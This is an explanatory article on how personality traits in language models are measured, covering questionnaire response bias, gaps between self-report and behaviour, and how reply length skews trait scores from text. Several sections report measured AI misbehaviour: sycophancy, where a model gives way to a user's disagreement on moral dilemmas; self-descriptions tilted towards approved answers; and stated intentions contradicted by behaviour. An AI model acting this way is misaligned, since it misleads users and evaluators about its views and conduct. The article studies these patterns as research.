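# Separating response length from personality traits in evaluations of language models

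## What a personality score for a language model is

A personality score for a language model is a number meant to measure how strongly the model shows a trait such as openness or agreeableness. Researchers borrow the traits, and often the tests, from the study of human personality. They use the scores to compare models or to track one model across rounds of training.

Suppose a developer retrains a chat model, and afterwards its replies are shorter and its scores for openness and agreeableness are lower. The training may have changed the model's character, so that it writes with less curiosity and kindness. Or the model may behave much as before but write less, so that a scorer finds fewer signs of those traits. Both could be partly true, and the drop in scores looks the same either way. But the developer would go back to the training data if they believed the first explanation, and might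 leave the model alone if they believed the second.

### Traits, dispositions and the Big Five

*A methodology for creating and validating psychological stories* gives the textbook definition of a trait as an enduring personal characteristic that shows in a pattern of behaviour across situations. Most personality psychologists work with five broad traits, the Big Five. Openness is curiosity, imagination and a taste for new ideas and art. Conscientiousness is orderliness and diligence, and extraversion is energy and talkativeness. Agreeableness is kindness and a readiness to cooperate, and neuroticism is a tendency towards anxiety and distress. Each trait is a continuous scale, so a person is more or less agreeable rather than an "agreeable type".

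The five traits came largely from the adjectives people use to describe one another. Psychologists collected these adjectives and looked for groups that rise and fall together in people's ratings. Agreeableness, for example, runs from "uncooperative" to "cooperative", and openness runs from "uninquisitive" to "curious".

High and low agreeableness are easy to tell apart in a reply. *BIG5-CHAT* (2024) presents a dataset of dialogues with high and low versions of each trait. In one dialogue, a man called Sharif tells a friend he is glad he could help her out of a tough spot. The high-agreeableness reply begins "Sharif, I'm so grateful for your help," and the low-agreeableness reply begins "Save it, Sharif."

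Openness shows more in what a text is about. In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) instructed Google's Flan-PaLM 540B to write social media updates as a person with an extreme level of a trait. For very high openness, the model produced posts about a visit to an art museum and a planned trip to the Great Wall of China. For very low openness, it produced a political quarrel in which someone would rather discuss the Super Bowl. The low-openness text also expressed conservative views, so a scorer could detect the politics instead of the trait. The researchers suspect that biases in the training data tie some traits to particular kinds of people.

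A trait score is supposed to measure a disposition, which is a stable tendency to behave in a certain way across prompts and settings. For a language model, the word describes a tendency in the text it produces and implies no inner life. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) uses the word this way for the advice that models give to users, and sets aside the question of sentience. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (Shao, Tao and colleagues, 2026) warns against treating regularities in output as internal psychological states.

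A stable trait can show itself differently in different settings. *Personality Expression Across Contexts* (Han, Kwon and Gratch, 2026) draws on Whole Trait Theory, which describes a human personality trait as a spread of momentary states around a steady average. An extravert can be chatty at a party and terse in a negotiation. On this view, a model's disposition is a pattern across many replies, so a score from one prompt is weak evidence of it. Researchers disagree about whether models have dispositions steady enough to deserve the name, and the title of *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) states a skeptical position.

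*Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann et al., 2025) uses "personality" more loosely, to mean any characteristic that distinguishes one model's responses from other models' and that people would not normally call a capability. Verbosity is a personality trait under this definition, so the retrained model's shorter replies are themselves a change in personality. Whether a trait has changed or only the length has is a question only for traits that have a meaning apart from length, such as openness and agreeableness. Extraversion is only partly separate from length, because talking a lot is part of what psychologists mean by it.

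### Two routes to a score

One way to get a personality score is with a self-report questionnaire. The researcher gives the model short statements, called items, and the model rates how well each describes it, usually on a five-point scale. A typical item is "I see myself as someone who is talkative". Some items describe the opposite of the trait. *Mind Reading or Misreading?* (2025) lists "Don't talk a lot" and "Have little to say" among the items for low extraversion. The researcher reverses the ratings on these items, then combines the ratings for each trait into one score.

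Studies administer the items differently. Serapio-García and colleagues presented each item separately so that one answer could not influence the next. They compared the probabilities the model assigned to the possible answers and took the most likely one, so the model did not write anything. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, had the models generate their ratings, gave each item to each model 30 times in fresh conversations, and averaged the results.

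Either way, the answer becomes a point on a scale, so the length of the model's prose doesn't directly affect the score. But the score depends on the model's description of itself, which Contreras found to be a poor guide to how people rate its behaviour.

The other approach is to have the model write open-ended replies, which a person or a program then scores. Researchers often use situational judgement tests, in which the model reads about a situation and says what it would do. Blas, Jia and Ferrara (2026), in *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models*, give the example of walking home and coming across children throwing rocks at a tied-up dog. Others use conversation. Cho, Kim and Cheong (2026), in *FATE-5*, had pairs of agents talk for ten turns on topics chosen to bring out a particular trait, such as travel and music for openness, and a stranger in need or a quarrel with a friend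 for agreeableness. The choice of topic matters a lot. A request to convert miles into kilometres, for example, gives even a very agreeable model little chance to show agreeableness.

A study can also combine the two routes. Taubenfeld and colleagues turned questionnaire statements into realistic requests for advice, each with two opposed courses of action. The models answered in free text and were told to commit to one course. The researchers measured each trait as the share of a model's replies that recommended the action showing that trait, such as the empathetic action rather than the detached one.

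Different tests can give the same model quite different personality scores. In *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026), Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta, scored 57.5 for extraversion on one questionnaire, 74.0 on another, and about 39 when scored on its open-ended replies. Saying that a model "is extraverted" therefore means little without specifying the test.

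### Three ways of scoring text

The simplest way to turn a model's text into a personality score is to count words from a list. The best-known tool, Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), sorts words into categories such as positive emotion, anger or pronouns and counts how much of the text falls into each. The researcher then looks at the categories that earlier studies of people have linked to the trait. Han and colleagues did this for agents instructed to be high or low in agreeableness. In small talk, the high-agreeableness agents scored 10.3 on positive-emotion words and the low-agreeableness agents scored 4.6. A big advantage of this method is that anyone can check the word list and repeat the count. But the count ignores context, so "I'm not happy about this" adds one to the tally for "happy".

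A trained classifier is a program that has learned from examples which patterns in text go with which trait. Serapio-García and colleagues used one called Apply Magic Sauce, whose scores for text written by people correlate moderately with those people's questionnaire results. A classifier can use patterns that no list contains, but it is harder to inspect. Its accuracy on human writing also may not carry over to chatbots, because an answer with headings and bullet points differs from the status updates it learned from.

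The third kind of scorer is a judge, a language model that rates another model's replies against a written rubric. Han and colleagues applied all three kinds of scorer to the same conversations. They told their judge to act as an expert personality psychologist and gave it a description of the task and criteria for high and low levels of each trait. It returned a rating from 1 to 5 with a short rationale. Unlike a word list or their classifier, the judge could take the setting into account.

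A judge's task can be much narrower than this. Findeis and colleagues give the judge two replies to the same prompt and ask which one shows more of a trait, reasoning that a relative judgement is often easier than an absolute one. In the advice scenarios of Taubenfeld and colleagues, the judge only decides which of two prepared actions a reply recommends. The researchers checked 100 of these decisions by hand and agreed with all of them. A narrower task probably makes the score depend less on the judge's general preferences in writing, including any preference for long answers.

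There is decent evidence that language models can read personality from human text. In *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026) had seven commercial models score people's streams of thought and video diaries. The scores matched the people's own questionnaire results about as well as established methods do, and the average across models did best. This is reassuring about model judges in general, but it doesn't show that they read a chatbot's text equally well, and a chatbot has no trustworthy self-report to check them against. Human raters are the obvious alternative, but they are expensive. Contreras had model judges rate all 2,500 samples in the study and people rate only 300 of them.

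### Tokens and the length of a reply

A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are short words, pieces of longer words, or punctuation marks. It produces a reply one token at a time until it generates a stop signal or reaches a limit. Model families split text differently, so the same paragraph can have different token counts in different models. When comparing response lengths between models, it is safer to count words or to use the same splitting method for all of them.

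The number of tokens a model produces depends on more than its disposition, most obviously on the prompt. Serapio-García and colleagues, for example, told their models that each status update "must be verbose". Personas also matter. Agents that Han and colleagues instructed to be high in openness averaged 18 words per sentence in small talk, while those instructed to be low averaged 14. This shows that a trait instruction can change the amount of text as well as its tone, though longer sentences don't necessarily mean longer replies.

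Developers commonly train models on people's choices between pairs of replies. People tend to choose the wordier reply, so a model trained this way will probably drift towards longer replies even if nobody intended it. Findeis and colleagues measured this preference on a scale from −1 to 1, where zero means that a characteristic doesn't affect the choice. In a dataset called MultiPref, greater verbosity scored between 0.30 and 0.37, depending on the group of human annotators.

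Experimental settings also affect reply length. Researchers usually cap the number of tokens, and a low cap cuts replies off. Blas and colleagues allowed 48 tokens for generating short self-descriptions and 128 for test scenarios. Reasoning models, which write out working before they answer, also have a setting for how much working to do. In *LEX-EC*, Harbison and Goel (2026) ran the reasoning models that labelled their texts at medium effort with a cap of 3,000 tokens. If the working counts towards the cap, more of it leaves less room for the visible reply. If two conditions differ in their caps by accident, length is a confounder, an outside factor that distorts the comparison. But length is a mediator, part of how the training had its effect, if retraining itself shortened the replies.

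### Reliability and validity

Reliability is whether a measurement gives the same result again. Validity is whether it measures what its users claim it measures.

Researchers can check the consistency of a personality score in several ways. They can repeat the whole test, as Shao and colleagues did five times for each model and language. They can also check whether the items for one trait agree with each other, usually with Cronbach's alpha, which approaches 1 when the item scores rise and fall together. For open-ended replies, they can also check whether two scorers give the same text similar marks.

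Reliability comes first because an inconsistent score cannot correlate strongly with anything. In the standard theory, the correlation between two measures cannot exceed the square root of the product of their reliabilities. The human ratings in Contreras had reliabilities between 0.31 and 0.62, depending on the trait, so even a perfect questionnaire could have correlated with them at only about 0.55 to 0.78.

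Validity is harder to establish because no one can look up a model's true openness. Serapio-García and colleagues divide it into three parts. Two tests of the same trait should agree (convergent validity), a test should be relatively unrelated to measures of other things (discriminant validity), and scores should relate to outside outcomes in the expected direction, as low agreeableness relates to aggression in people (criterion validity). The average correlation between two Big Five questionnaires was 0.90 for GPT-4o but 0.05 for PaLM 62B, a model not trained to follow instructions. Since the questionnaires were the same, a test's validity depends on the model it is used on, and a developer cannot assume that the test will still be valid after retraining.

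Length mainly threatens discriminant validity. A program that counted the words in a reply and reported the total as "openness" would be perfectly reliable, because it would give the same reply the same score every time. It might even correlate with better measures of openness, if curious replies tend to be longer, but it would be measuring length, not openness. Real scorers are less crude, but they can still depend partly on length, and repeating the test will never reveal this.

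Agreement between two similar judges does not show that a trait score is valid. *LEX-EC* notes that a plausible trait label need not be valid, since a model may return as confident a judgement for a single sentence as for a rich text. *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that two judges from different companies give similar trait scores, but treats this only as evidence that the judges are consistent with each other, not that people would score the dialogues the same way. If both judges rated longer replies as more open, they would agree closely about which model is more open, and could both be wrong.

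## What personality questionnaires measure in language models

Because each answer is a point on a scale, a questionnaire seems to be an easy way to avoid the length problem. The developer whose retrained model writes shorter replies could give both versions the same questionnaire and compare the scores without considering length.

A questionnaire score has to depend on the trait it is meant to measure, but in language models it often depends on other things. Some models favour one end of the scale regardless of what the item is about. Models trained as assistants tend to give the answer that people would approve of. A model's description of itself also predicts its behaviour only weakly. A questionnaire therefore replaces one source of error with several others, and whether that is an improvement depends on how large they are.

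### Scoring forward and reversed items

Forward items describe the high end of a trait such as extraversion ("is talkative"), and reversed items describe the low end ("tends to be quiet"). If ratings run from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"), the researcher subtracts each reversed item's rating from 6, so that a 2 becomes a 4. The trait score is then the average of the ratings for all its items.

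Questionnaires include reversed items to catch respondents who answer without regard to content. Suppose a model answers 4 ("agree") to everything, agreeing both that it is talkative and that it is quiet. Its forward items average 4, and its reversed items average 2 after each answer is subtracted from 6. With equal numbers of each, the score is 3. That score would normally suggest moderate extraversion, but these answers carry no information about extraversion.

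In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) give formulas that separate the trait from this leaning, which they call response bias. Let F be the average rating on the forward items and R the average rating on the reversed items before any subtraction. On a five-point scale:

- trait = 3 + (F − R) / 2
- bias = (F + R) / 2 − 3

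The trait pushes F and R in opposite directions, so it shows in their difference. The bias pushes both the same way, so it shows in their sum. Three invented models illustrate this:

| Model | F | R | Trait | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraverted, no bias | 4 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Agrees with everything | 4 | 4 | 3 | +1 |
| Extraverted, leans towards agreeing | 4.5 | 2.5 | 4 | +0.5 |

If a share p of the items is reversed, the ordinary score equals the trait plus (1 − 2p) times the bias, so the bias cancels out only when half the items are reversed. Many tests are far from balanced. In the Big Five Inventory, a common 44-item questionnaire, the openness scale has eight forward items and two reversed ones, while the agreeableness scale has five and four. A model that answers 4 to everything would score 3.6 for openness and 3.1 for agreeableness purely because of how the items are worded.

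This bias also affects comparisons of a model before and after retraining. If retraining reduced that model's bias from +1 to 0, its openness score would fall by 0.6 points with no change in openness. The developer would have avoided the effect of response length, but the change in bias would still confound the comparison.

### Response bias in real models

Researchers noticed early that models contradict themselves on reversed items. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, found that models often agreed both that they were introverted and that they were extraverted, which is highly unusual in people.

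Meyer and colleagues measured how much of the difference between models comes from this. They gave a 300-item Big Five questionnaire to 56 instruction-tuned models (46 open and 10 proprietary) and compared the results with those of 20,993 people. They presented each item in a new conversation, using the same wording that people had seen.

The test uses the correlation between F and R across respondents. If respondents differ mainly in extraversion, those with a high F should have a low R, and the correlation is negative. If they differ mainly in bias, F and R rise and fall together, and the correlation is positive. Across the five traits, the correlations ran from −0.69 to −0.82 in people and from +0.61 to +0.81 in the models.

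Under the formulas above, a correlation r of this kind means that bias accounts for (1 + r) / 2 of the variation between respondents. For neuroticism, the models' correlation was 0.68, so bias accounted for 84% of the variation between them. Across the five traits, bias accounted for 81–90% of the variation between models and 9–16% of the variation between people.

Five of the models gave the same number to every item, an extreme case of the example above. Leaving them out lowered the correlations only to between 0.55 and 0.74. The result also barely changed when the researchers dropped the reversed items that contained a "not", so negation did not explain it either.

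Some models leaned towards agreement and others towards disagreement, so sycophancy, the tendency of assistants to agree with their users, can't fully explain the bias. Meyer and colleagues don't offer a firm explanation.

This bias should be somewhat concerning to someone who works with the best current models, but less so than the headline figures suggest. Most of the 56 models were open ones with between 1 and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). The ten proprietary models had less bias. They had about as much as the typical person on agreeableness and conscientiousness, and about twice as much on openness and extraversion. Ten models are too few to say much about how proprietary models differ from one another.

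The bias also undermines Cronbach's alpha, the usual check on whether a trait's items agree with each other. If nearly all the items are forward ones, a model's bias moves all of its answers together, which looks like agreement. Across 29 personality and risk tests, Meyer and colleagues found that models appeared less consistent as the share of reversed items rose (a correlation of −0.95, against −0.41 in people). On tests with almost no reversed items, alpha was 0.85 to 0.96, which psychologists consider good to excellent, but consistency fell to about zero on balanced tests. A high alpha from a model is therefore good evidence of consistency only if the test has many reversed items.

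### Whether the items fit a language model

Even an unbiased respondent can only give meaningful answers to questions that apply to it. A person can say whether "I like to go to parties" is true of them, but it's unclear what a true answer from a chatbot would be.

In *Personality Without Persons?*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) first examined whether the items in five Big Five questionnaires were suitable for describing language models. The original human items were not suitable enough, but items adapted for language models could be. They then gave the most suitable questionnaire to 244 models from 49 families. Differences between models accounted for only 3% of the total variation in scores.

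The 3% is a share of all the variation in the scores, while the 81–90% that Meyer and colleagues attribute to bias is a share of only the variation between models. The two studies used different models and different items, so the figures should not be multiplied together. Still, models differ little on these questionnaires, and much of that difference may have nothing to do with personality.

Zierahn and colleagues also checked whether the models' answers form five groups, as people's answers do, and found that four of the five traits were not distinct, with correlations of at least 0.92 between them. Sühr and colleagues had also failed to find the human five-factor structure.

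If a model's openness and agreeableness scores fall together on a questionnaire, the developer might be seeing a single change that lowered both. A psychologist who saw the same drops in a person would count two changes, because these traits are largely separate in people.

Models sometimes fail to answer questionnaire items. Shao and colleagues gave seven psychological tests to nine commercial models in Chinese and English. Even with up to five attempts per item, they got no usable answer to 13% of the items. The rate was 2% for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite and 38% for DeepSeek-V3.2. On the Big Five questionnaire, items about emotional stability (the opposite of neuroticism) and extraversion were the most likely to go unanswered, at 27% and 25%. Items about dominance or harming others rarely went unanswered, perhaps because a model can reject those on principle without describing its feelings or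 a social life.

Missing answers can distort a score. Shao and colleagues averaged whatever items a model answered, which is a common choice. But if a model skips more reversed items than forward ones, the two no longer balance and the bias returns. Response length can also affect scores by causing missing answers. The researchers capped each answer at 32 tokens, so a model that opens with a remark about being an AI could reach the cap before giving a number. They recorded refusals and unusable answers under the same code, so readers can't tell how often this happened.

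### Approved answers

Reversed items can correct for a model's tendency to agree with everything, but not for social desirability, the tendency to give answers people would approve of. A model with this tendency agrees that it is forgiving and disagrees that it is quarrelsome, as an agreeable model would. In the formulas above, social desirability therefore counts as part of the trait, so balancing the items doesn't remove it.

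Training models as assistants shifts their self-descriptions towards socially desirable traits. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compared six base models, which had only learned to predict text, with versions that developers had trained further as assistants. The assistants described themselves as more open, more agreeable and less neurotic. Zierahn and colleagues found a similar shift in their own pairs of models.

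The assistants' self-ratings may be accurate. Developers train assistants to be helpful and polite, so perhaps they really are more agreeable than the base models. A questionnaire can't distinguish real agreeableness from a tendency to give approved answers, because both would produce the same ratings. It helps to know whether a model can identify the trait an item measures, since that makes an approved answer easy to produce.

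Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, showed models an item and a definition of a trait or value, and asked whether the item measured it. On a score where 1 is perfect, the models averaged between 0.69 and 0.83 for items from four well-known questionnaires, but only 0.09 when the items were realistic requests paired with possible replies.

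The researchers then rewrote the questionnaire items to make the trait less obvious. For example, "Is talkative" became "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say". If a model has a steady trait, it should answer the new items about as consistently as the old ones. In all eight models, the answers to the Big Five items became less consistent. The trait an item belonged to explained 49% of the variation in ratings on the original items and 24% on the rewritten ones, where chance alone would give about 9%.

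So roughly half of the apparent consistency depended on obvious wording. The other half could reflect a real disposition, but it could also come from the models recognising what the items measure, since they could still do this for many of the rewritten items (their recognition score fell only from 0.85 to 0.68). A long, concrete item may also be harder to answer than a short one for reasons unrelated to the trait.

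### Stable answers and unstable ones

Studies disagree about whether a model's answers are repeatable. In *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2026) tested 25 open models with up to 685 billion parameters. They put the questions in 250 different orders and reworded each question in 100 ways. They mostly used a setting that removes randomness from the model's choice of words, so any difference in the answers in those runs had to come from the change in the prompt.

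Reordering the questions alone caused large shifts in scores. Larger models gave steadier scores, but even those with over 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3 points on the five-point scale. Rewording the questions caused more variation than reordering them in the four largest models tested, but the difference was not significant in the 19 smaller ones. Questions adapted for language models produced no steadier scores than the originals.

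Allowing a model to reason before answering generally made its answers more variable, because the model could produce a different justification each time and arrive at a different number. Text length can also matter here, because the reasoning behind a single-digit answer can be short or long.

These figures are for single questions. A trait score averages about nine of them, so some of the variation cancels out, although less than if each question varied independently. A trait score therefore probably varies by less than 0.3 points, but a developer who sees a difference of 0.1 or 0.2 between two versions of a model shouldn't conclude much from it without trying other orders and wordings.

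Shao and colleagues report much more favourable results. They found that repeated runs of the same test agreed closely and that the nine models had recognisably different profiles. A classifier trained on four of the five runs identified which model had produced each set of answers in the remaining run 81–83% of the time, compared with 11% expected from guessing. The model could be identified from the pattern of unanswered items alone in 67–78% of cases. A classifier trained on the English answers identified models from their Chinese answers with up to 78% accuracy.

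Both sets of results can be true because the studies used different procedures. Shao and colleagues sent the same items with the same instructions every time, each as a separate request. Tosato and colleagues changed the order or the wording, and in most of their experiments the earlier questions and answers stayed in the conversation, where they could influence later answers. A model can answer the same prompt consistently but respond differently when the prompt changes slightly. When Shao and colleagues tried a second version of their instructions, some models shifted, although the GPT-5.4 models changed little.

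A profile can also be reproducible without measuring personality. If one model answered 4 to every item and another answered 2, a classifier would tell them apart perfectly, in any language and on any day, without learning anything about their traits. Meyer and colleagues found that real response biases are similarly stable within tests of the same kind. Shao and colleagues are careful to call their profiles response signatures. They have good evidence that the signatures exist, but it doesn't show developers what a change in one of them means.

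### Self-reports and behaviour

The most direct way to test whether a questionnaire measures a disposition is to compare its scores with behaviour. Contreras had already found that models' self-reports were a poor guide to how people rated the models' behaviour, and several other studies have compared questionnaire scores with other kinds of behaviour.

Song and colleagues took 104 real requests for help or advice, each with five prepared replies, and calculated how likely each model was to write each reply. In earlier work, 681 people had rated how close each reply was to their own thinking and had filled in questionnaires. A reply counted as agreeable, for example, if agreeable people tended to identify with it. The researchers then ranked the five traits by the average probability of their replies.

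Each model's ranking of the Big Five traits was similar on a long and a short questionnaire, with an average correlation of 0.77. The ranking from its replies had a correlation of only 0.26 with the long questionnaire and 0.11 with the short one. With just five traits to rank, the correlation for any one model is very noisy, and for the long questionnaire it ranged from −0.50 to 0.90. But the researchers found a similar gap for ten personal values, such as benevolence and power, where the rankings are less noisy. People's questionnaire answers did predict which replies they identified with, so questionnaires and replies are not simply unrelated.

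Reply length affects this measure because the probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so each extra token makes the reply less probable. A trait whose prepared replies were long would rank low for that reason alone. Song and colleagues repeated the analysis with an average per token, which removes this penalty. Some of the correlations changed, but the gap between questionnaires and replies remained.

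The prepared replies let the researchers use people's judgements of what each reply expresses, but a model writing its own reply might produce something quite different.

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues instead used tasks from psychology experiments. They gave 12 models trained as assistants questionnaires on the Big Five traits and self-control. They separately measured risk-taking in a card game, stereotyped associations, two aspects of honesty about confidence, and sycophancy, meaning how often a model changed its answer to a moral dilemma after seeing a user disagree. They used studies of people to work out which traits should go with which behaviour.

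Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% went in the direction found in people, close to the 50% expected by chance. For the largest Qwen model, 82% of links went in the expected direction, but the other models' results were consistent with chance.

They also instructed models to adopt an agreeable persona. Self-reported agreeableness rose sharply, but sycophancy hardly changed. An intervention can therefore greatly change a questionnaire score while barely changing a related behaviour. Still, sycophancy is only one behaviour, and a model could be kinder in tone without giving way more often on moral questions.

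The gap also appears in tests outside the Big Five. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung et al., 2026) found that scores on tests of sexism, racism and morality did not match models' behaviour in practical tasks, and sometimes ran in the opposite direction.

Broad traits predict single acts poorly in people too, with correlations that rarely exceed about 0.20. The models in the card game and the other tasks may therefore have been consistent enough, and the researchers may have asked them the wrong questions. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026), a later study by much of the same team, addressed this objection by comparing Big Five items with questions about the exact behaviour to be tested. Instead of rating whether it is cautious in general, a model would rate a statement such as "When making risky decisions in this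 card game, I intend to flip cards carefully".

The study tested 11 models on four tasks: the card game, sycophancy, honesty about confidence, and stereotyped associations. For each model, it varied the instructions, the sampling settings and the approach to the task described in the questions, which gave about 54 observations per comparison. It measured how well the ratings predicted the behaviour. In the first experiment, the questions and the task were in the same conversation.

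Answers to the specific questions correlated with the models' behavior at 0.40 on average when the stereotyped-association task was left out, which is within the range found in people. Including that task lowered the average to 0.25 because models that stated a stronger intention to avoid bias made more stereotyped associations. The researchers had expected this from similar findings in people, so leaving the task out is defensible, but both figures should be reported. The Big Five scores barely predicted behavior, with correlations of 0.06 to 0.07 at best on the three tasks.

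When the questions and the task were in separate conversations, the results depended on the behaviour:

| Behaviour | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Stereotyped associations | −0.59 | −0.66 |

For sycophancy, the link disappeared completely, most likely because the questions had acted as a kind of instruction. A model that has just endorsed a description of how to behave still has that text in its context when the task begins. Kocielnik and colleagues found support for this when they compared the same model's behaviour across the two arrangements. Its sycophancy in one was uncorrelated with its sycophancy in the other (−0.02), while its stereotyped associations were almost perfectly correlated (0.98).

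A disposition is supposed to hold across settings, so the separate conversations are the fairer test. In them, only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a clearly positive link overall.

These results are compatible with the earlier, more negative ones. Big Five scores failed to predict behaviour in both studies, whether or not the model could see its earlier answers. Specific questions can predict specific behaviour, but behaviours like sycophancy depend heavily on the conversation, so a model may have no steady tendency for a question to measure. The best evidence for self-reports so far concerns honesty about confidence, but that correlation compares one model with itself under different settings. Developers usually want to compare two models, or the same model before and after training, and a questionnaire that tracks differences between settings may not track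 those differences.

### What further training does to the answers

Further training tends to make questionnaire answers more stable. Rajput, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Drift in LLM Personality Induction*, trained five models to take on a requested personality, using essays by people labelled high or low on each Big Five trait. They tested how stable the answers were across three versions of the questionnaire, in which the model replied with numbers, phrases or letters.

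After training, the spread of the answers was about 15–33% smaller. GPT-3.5's fell from 1.80 to 1.23 on the version with numbers. The researchers then requested each of the 32 personalities that five high-or-low traits can form, and checked whether the model's questionnaire results matched on all five traits. The best of the trained models matched 3 of the 32, as did one untrained model, while chance would give 1.

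The trained models had become more consistent without becoming more accurate. The researchers calculated the spread over all 32 requested personalities, whose answers should differ from one another, so the smaller spread may partly mean that the trained models' answers depended less on the requested personality. Each model also went through each kind of training only once, so it's hard to know how much the results would vary if the training were repeated.

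In a closer parallel to the developer's situation, Song and colleagues compared four base models with the versions trained to follow instructions, using the questionnaire on values and the prepared replies. Scores for socially approved values rose in 11 of 12 comparisons on the questionnaire, but in the replies they rose in seven and fell in five. Training also changed the replies in similar ways across the four pairs, but the values that changed there were not the ones that changed on the questionnaire.

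Questionnaires are therefore a poor way to track a model's character through training. The scores will probably change, and they may become more stable and seem more trustworthy as training goes on, but neither is much evidence of how the model's replies have changed. The same caution applies to self-training, where a model learns from text that it or an earlier version wrote.

### Using a questionnaire beside scored text

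The developer can't use a questionnaire to determine whether length explains the lower scores on open-ended replies. Suppose the retrained model's replies score lower for agreeableness but its questionnaire score doesn't change. The model might be as agreeable as before and just write less. But self-reports and behaviour can change separately, so it might also have become less agreeable while still describing itself the same way. If both scores fall, a real change becomes somewhat more likely, but the questionnaire score could have fallen because of a change in response bias, and the text score because of length.

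A questionnaire does provide an easily collected record of how a model describes itself, in a format that fixes the visible length of the answer. Shao and colleagues showed that this record is specific enough to tell models apart, so it can help detect unintended changes in a model. If the answers change after retraining that should not have affected them, the model's replies are worth examining.

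For this purpose, the design of the test matters more than which well-known questionnaire is used. About half the items for each trait should be reversed, and the developer should report the forward and reversed averages separately to show any change in bias. Each item should be asked in a fresh conversation, and both versions of the model should get the same set of varied orders and wordings. The developer should also report the number of unanswered items, since a model that starts skipping questions can get a different score without changing any of its answers.

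If the developer cares about a particular behaviour, it makes sense to ask the model about it directly and to test it in a separate conversation. Checking first that the behaviour is consistent across conversations would save some effort, because a self-report can't predict a behaviour that isn't stable.

For traits like openness and agreeableness in ordinary use, a model's replies are better evidence than its questionnaire answers because the replies are what users see. But longer replies raise the score, so the developer has to find out by how much.

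## How response length changes trait scores taken from text

The effect of reply length on a trait score depends on how the score is calculated. Longer replies raise a score that counts signs of the trait, lower some measures of varied vocabulary, and can move a per-word score either way. The developer whose retrained model writes shorter replies therefore needs to know how short texts affect the score before attributing the drop in openness and agreeableness to length.

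### More chances to show a trait

Each sentence in a reply is a chance to show a trait. Call anything that the scorer counts as a sign of the trait a cue, such as a word of thanks for agreeableness or an unusual comparison for openness. Suppose each sentence has the same probability p of containing a cue, regardless of what the other sentences contain. The probability that one sentence has no cue is 1 − p, and the probability that all n sentences have none is (1 − p)^n. A reply of n sentences therefore contains at least one cue with probability

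1 − (1 − p)^n

If each sentence independently has a 10% chance of containing a cue of agreeableness, a 5-sentence reply contains at least one cue 41% of the time and a 15-sentence reply 79% of the time, even though the model is no more agreeable per sentence. To reach 79% in 5 sentences, a model would need cues in 27% of its sentences. A scorer that only checks whether a reply contains a cue therefore can't distinguish a model that writes replies three times as long from one that shows the trait nearly three times as often per sentence.

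The size of the effect depends on how common the cue is:

| Chance of a cue per sentence | At least one in 5 sentences | At least one in 15 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 14% |
| 10% | 41% | 79% |
| 30% | 83% | over 99% |
| 50% | 97% | over 99% |

Length has less effect on very common cues, which appear even in short replies, and on very rare ones, which are usually missing even from long replies. For these two lengths, 10% is close to the worst case.

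A word-list score that is the total number of cues has a simpler version of the same problem. The expected total is n times p, which is 0.5 for the short reply and 1.5 for the long one.

Real replies break both assumptions. Cues tend to cluster because a model that starts warmly will probably continue that way, so the chance of finding at least one cue depends less on length. The extra sentences in a longer reply may also differ in kind from the rest. Ten steps for resetting a router, for example, make a reply longer but add few chances to be kind.

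The same problem arises outside personality research whenever a scorer checks a reply against a list. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) notes that a longer answer has more chances to meet the criteria in the benchmark's rubric. To estimate the effect, the researchers asked two models for concise, default and detailed answers to 406 clinical scenarios, but they point out that these instructions changed the content of the answers as well as their length. Trait scores would have the same problem, since a model told to write more may also write something kinder.

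Longer replies can also contain more signs of the opposite trait. Suppose a model has an agreeable cue in 10% of its sentences and a disagreeable one in 2%, and the scorer subtracts the disagreeable count from the agreeable count. The expected score is 0.4 for 5 sentences and 1.2 for 15. Swapping the percentages gives −0.4 and −1.2. Greater length therefore moves this kind of score further from zero, so a calm model would look even less neurotic in its longer replies.

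### Rates per word

The obvious correction is to divide the number of cues by the length of the text. LIWC does this by reporting each category as a percentage of all words. Under the assumptions above, the average rate is then 10% at any length.

But the rate is noisier in short replies. For a true rate p of 10% and a reply of n sentences, its standard deviation is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, or about 0.13 for 5 sentences and 0.08 for 15. A 5-sentence reply can't have a rate of 10%, because one cue makes it 20%. Its rate is zero 59% of the time and at least twice the true rate the other 41%. A 15-sentence reply reaches twice the true rate only 18% of the time.

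Averaging over many replies removes most of this noise. With 400 replies per model, the standard deviation of the average is below 0.01 at either length. But the noise can bias the comparison if the researcher applies a cutoff to each reply before averaging. If a reply counts as "highly agreeable" when at least 20% of its sentences contain a cue, 41% of the short replies qualify and 18% of the long ones do. The model with short replies then looks more agreeable, although the two models differ only in reply length.

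Real texts show the same unevenness. Harbison and Goel compared Facebook statuses averaging 17 words with essays averaging 672. Several kinds of emotional word appeared in fewer of the statuses, but sometimes made up a substantial share of the text when they appeared, since a single word is 6% of a 17-word status.

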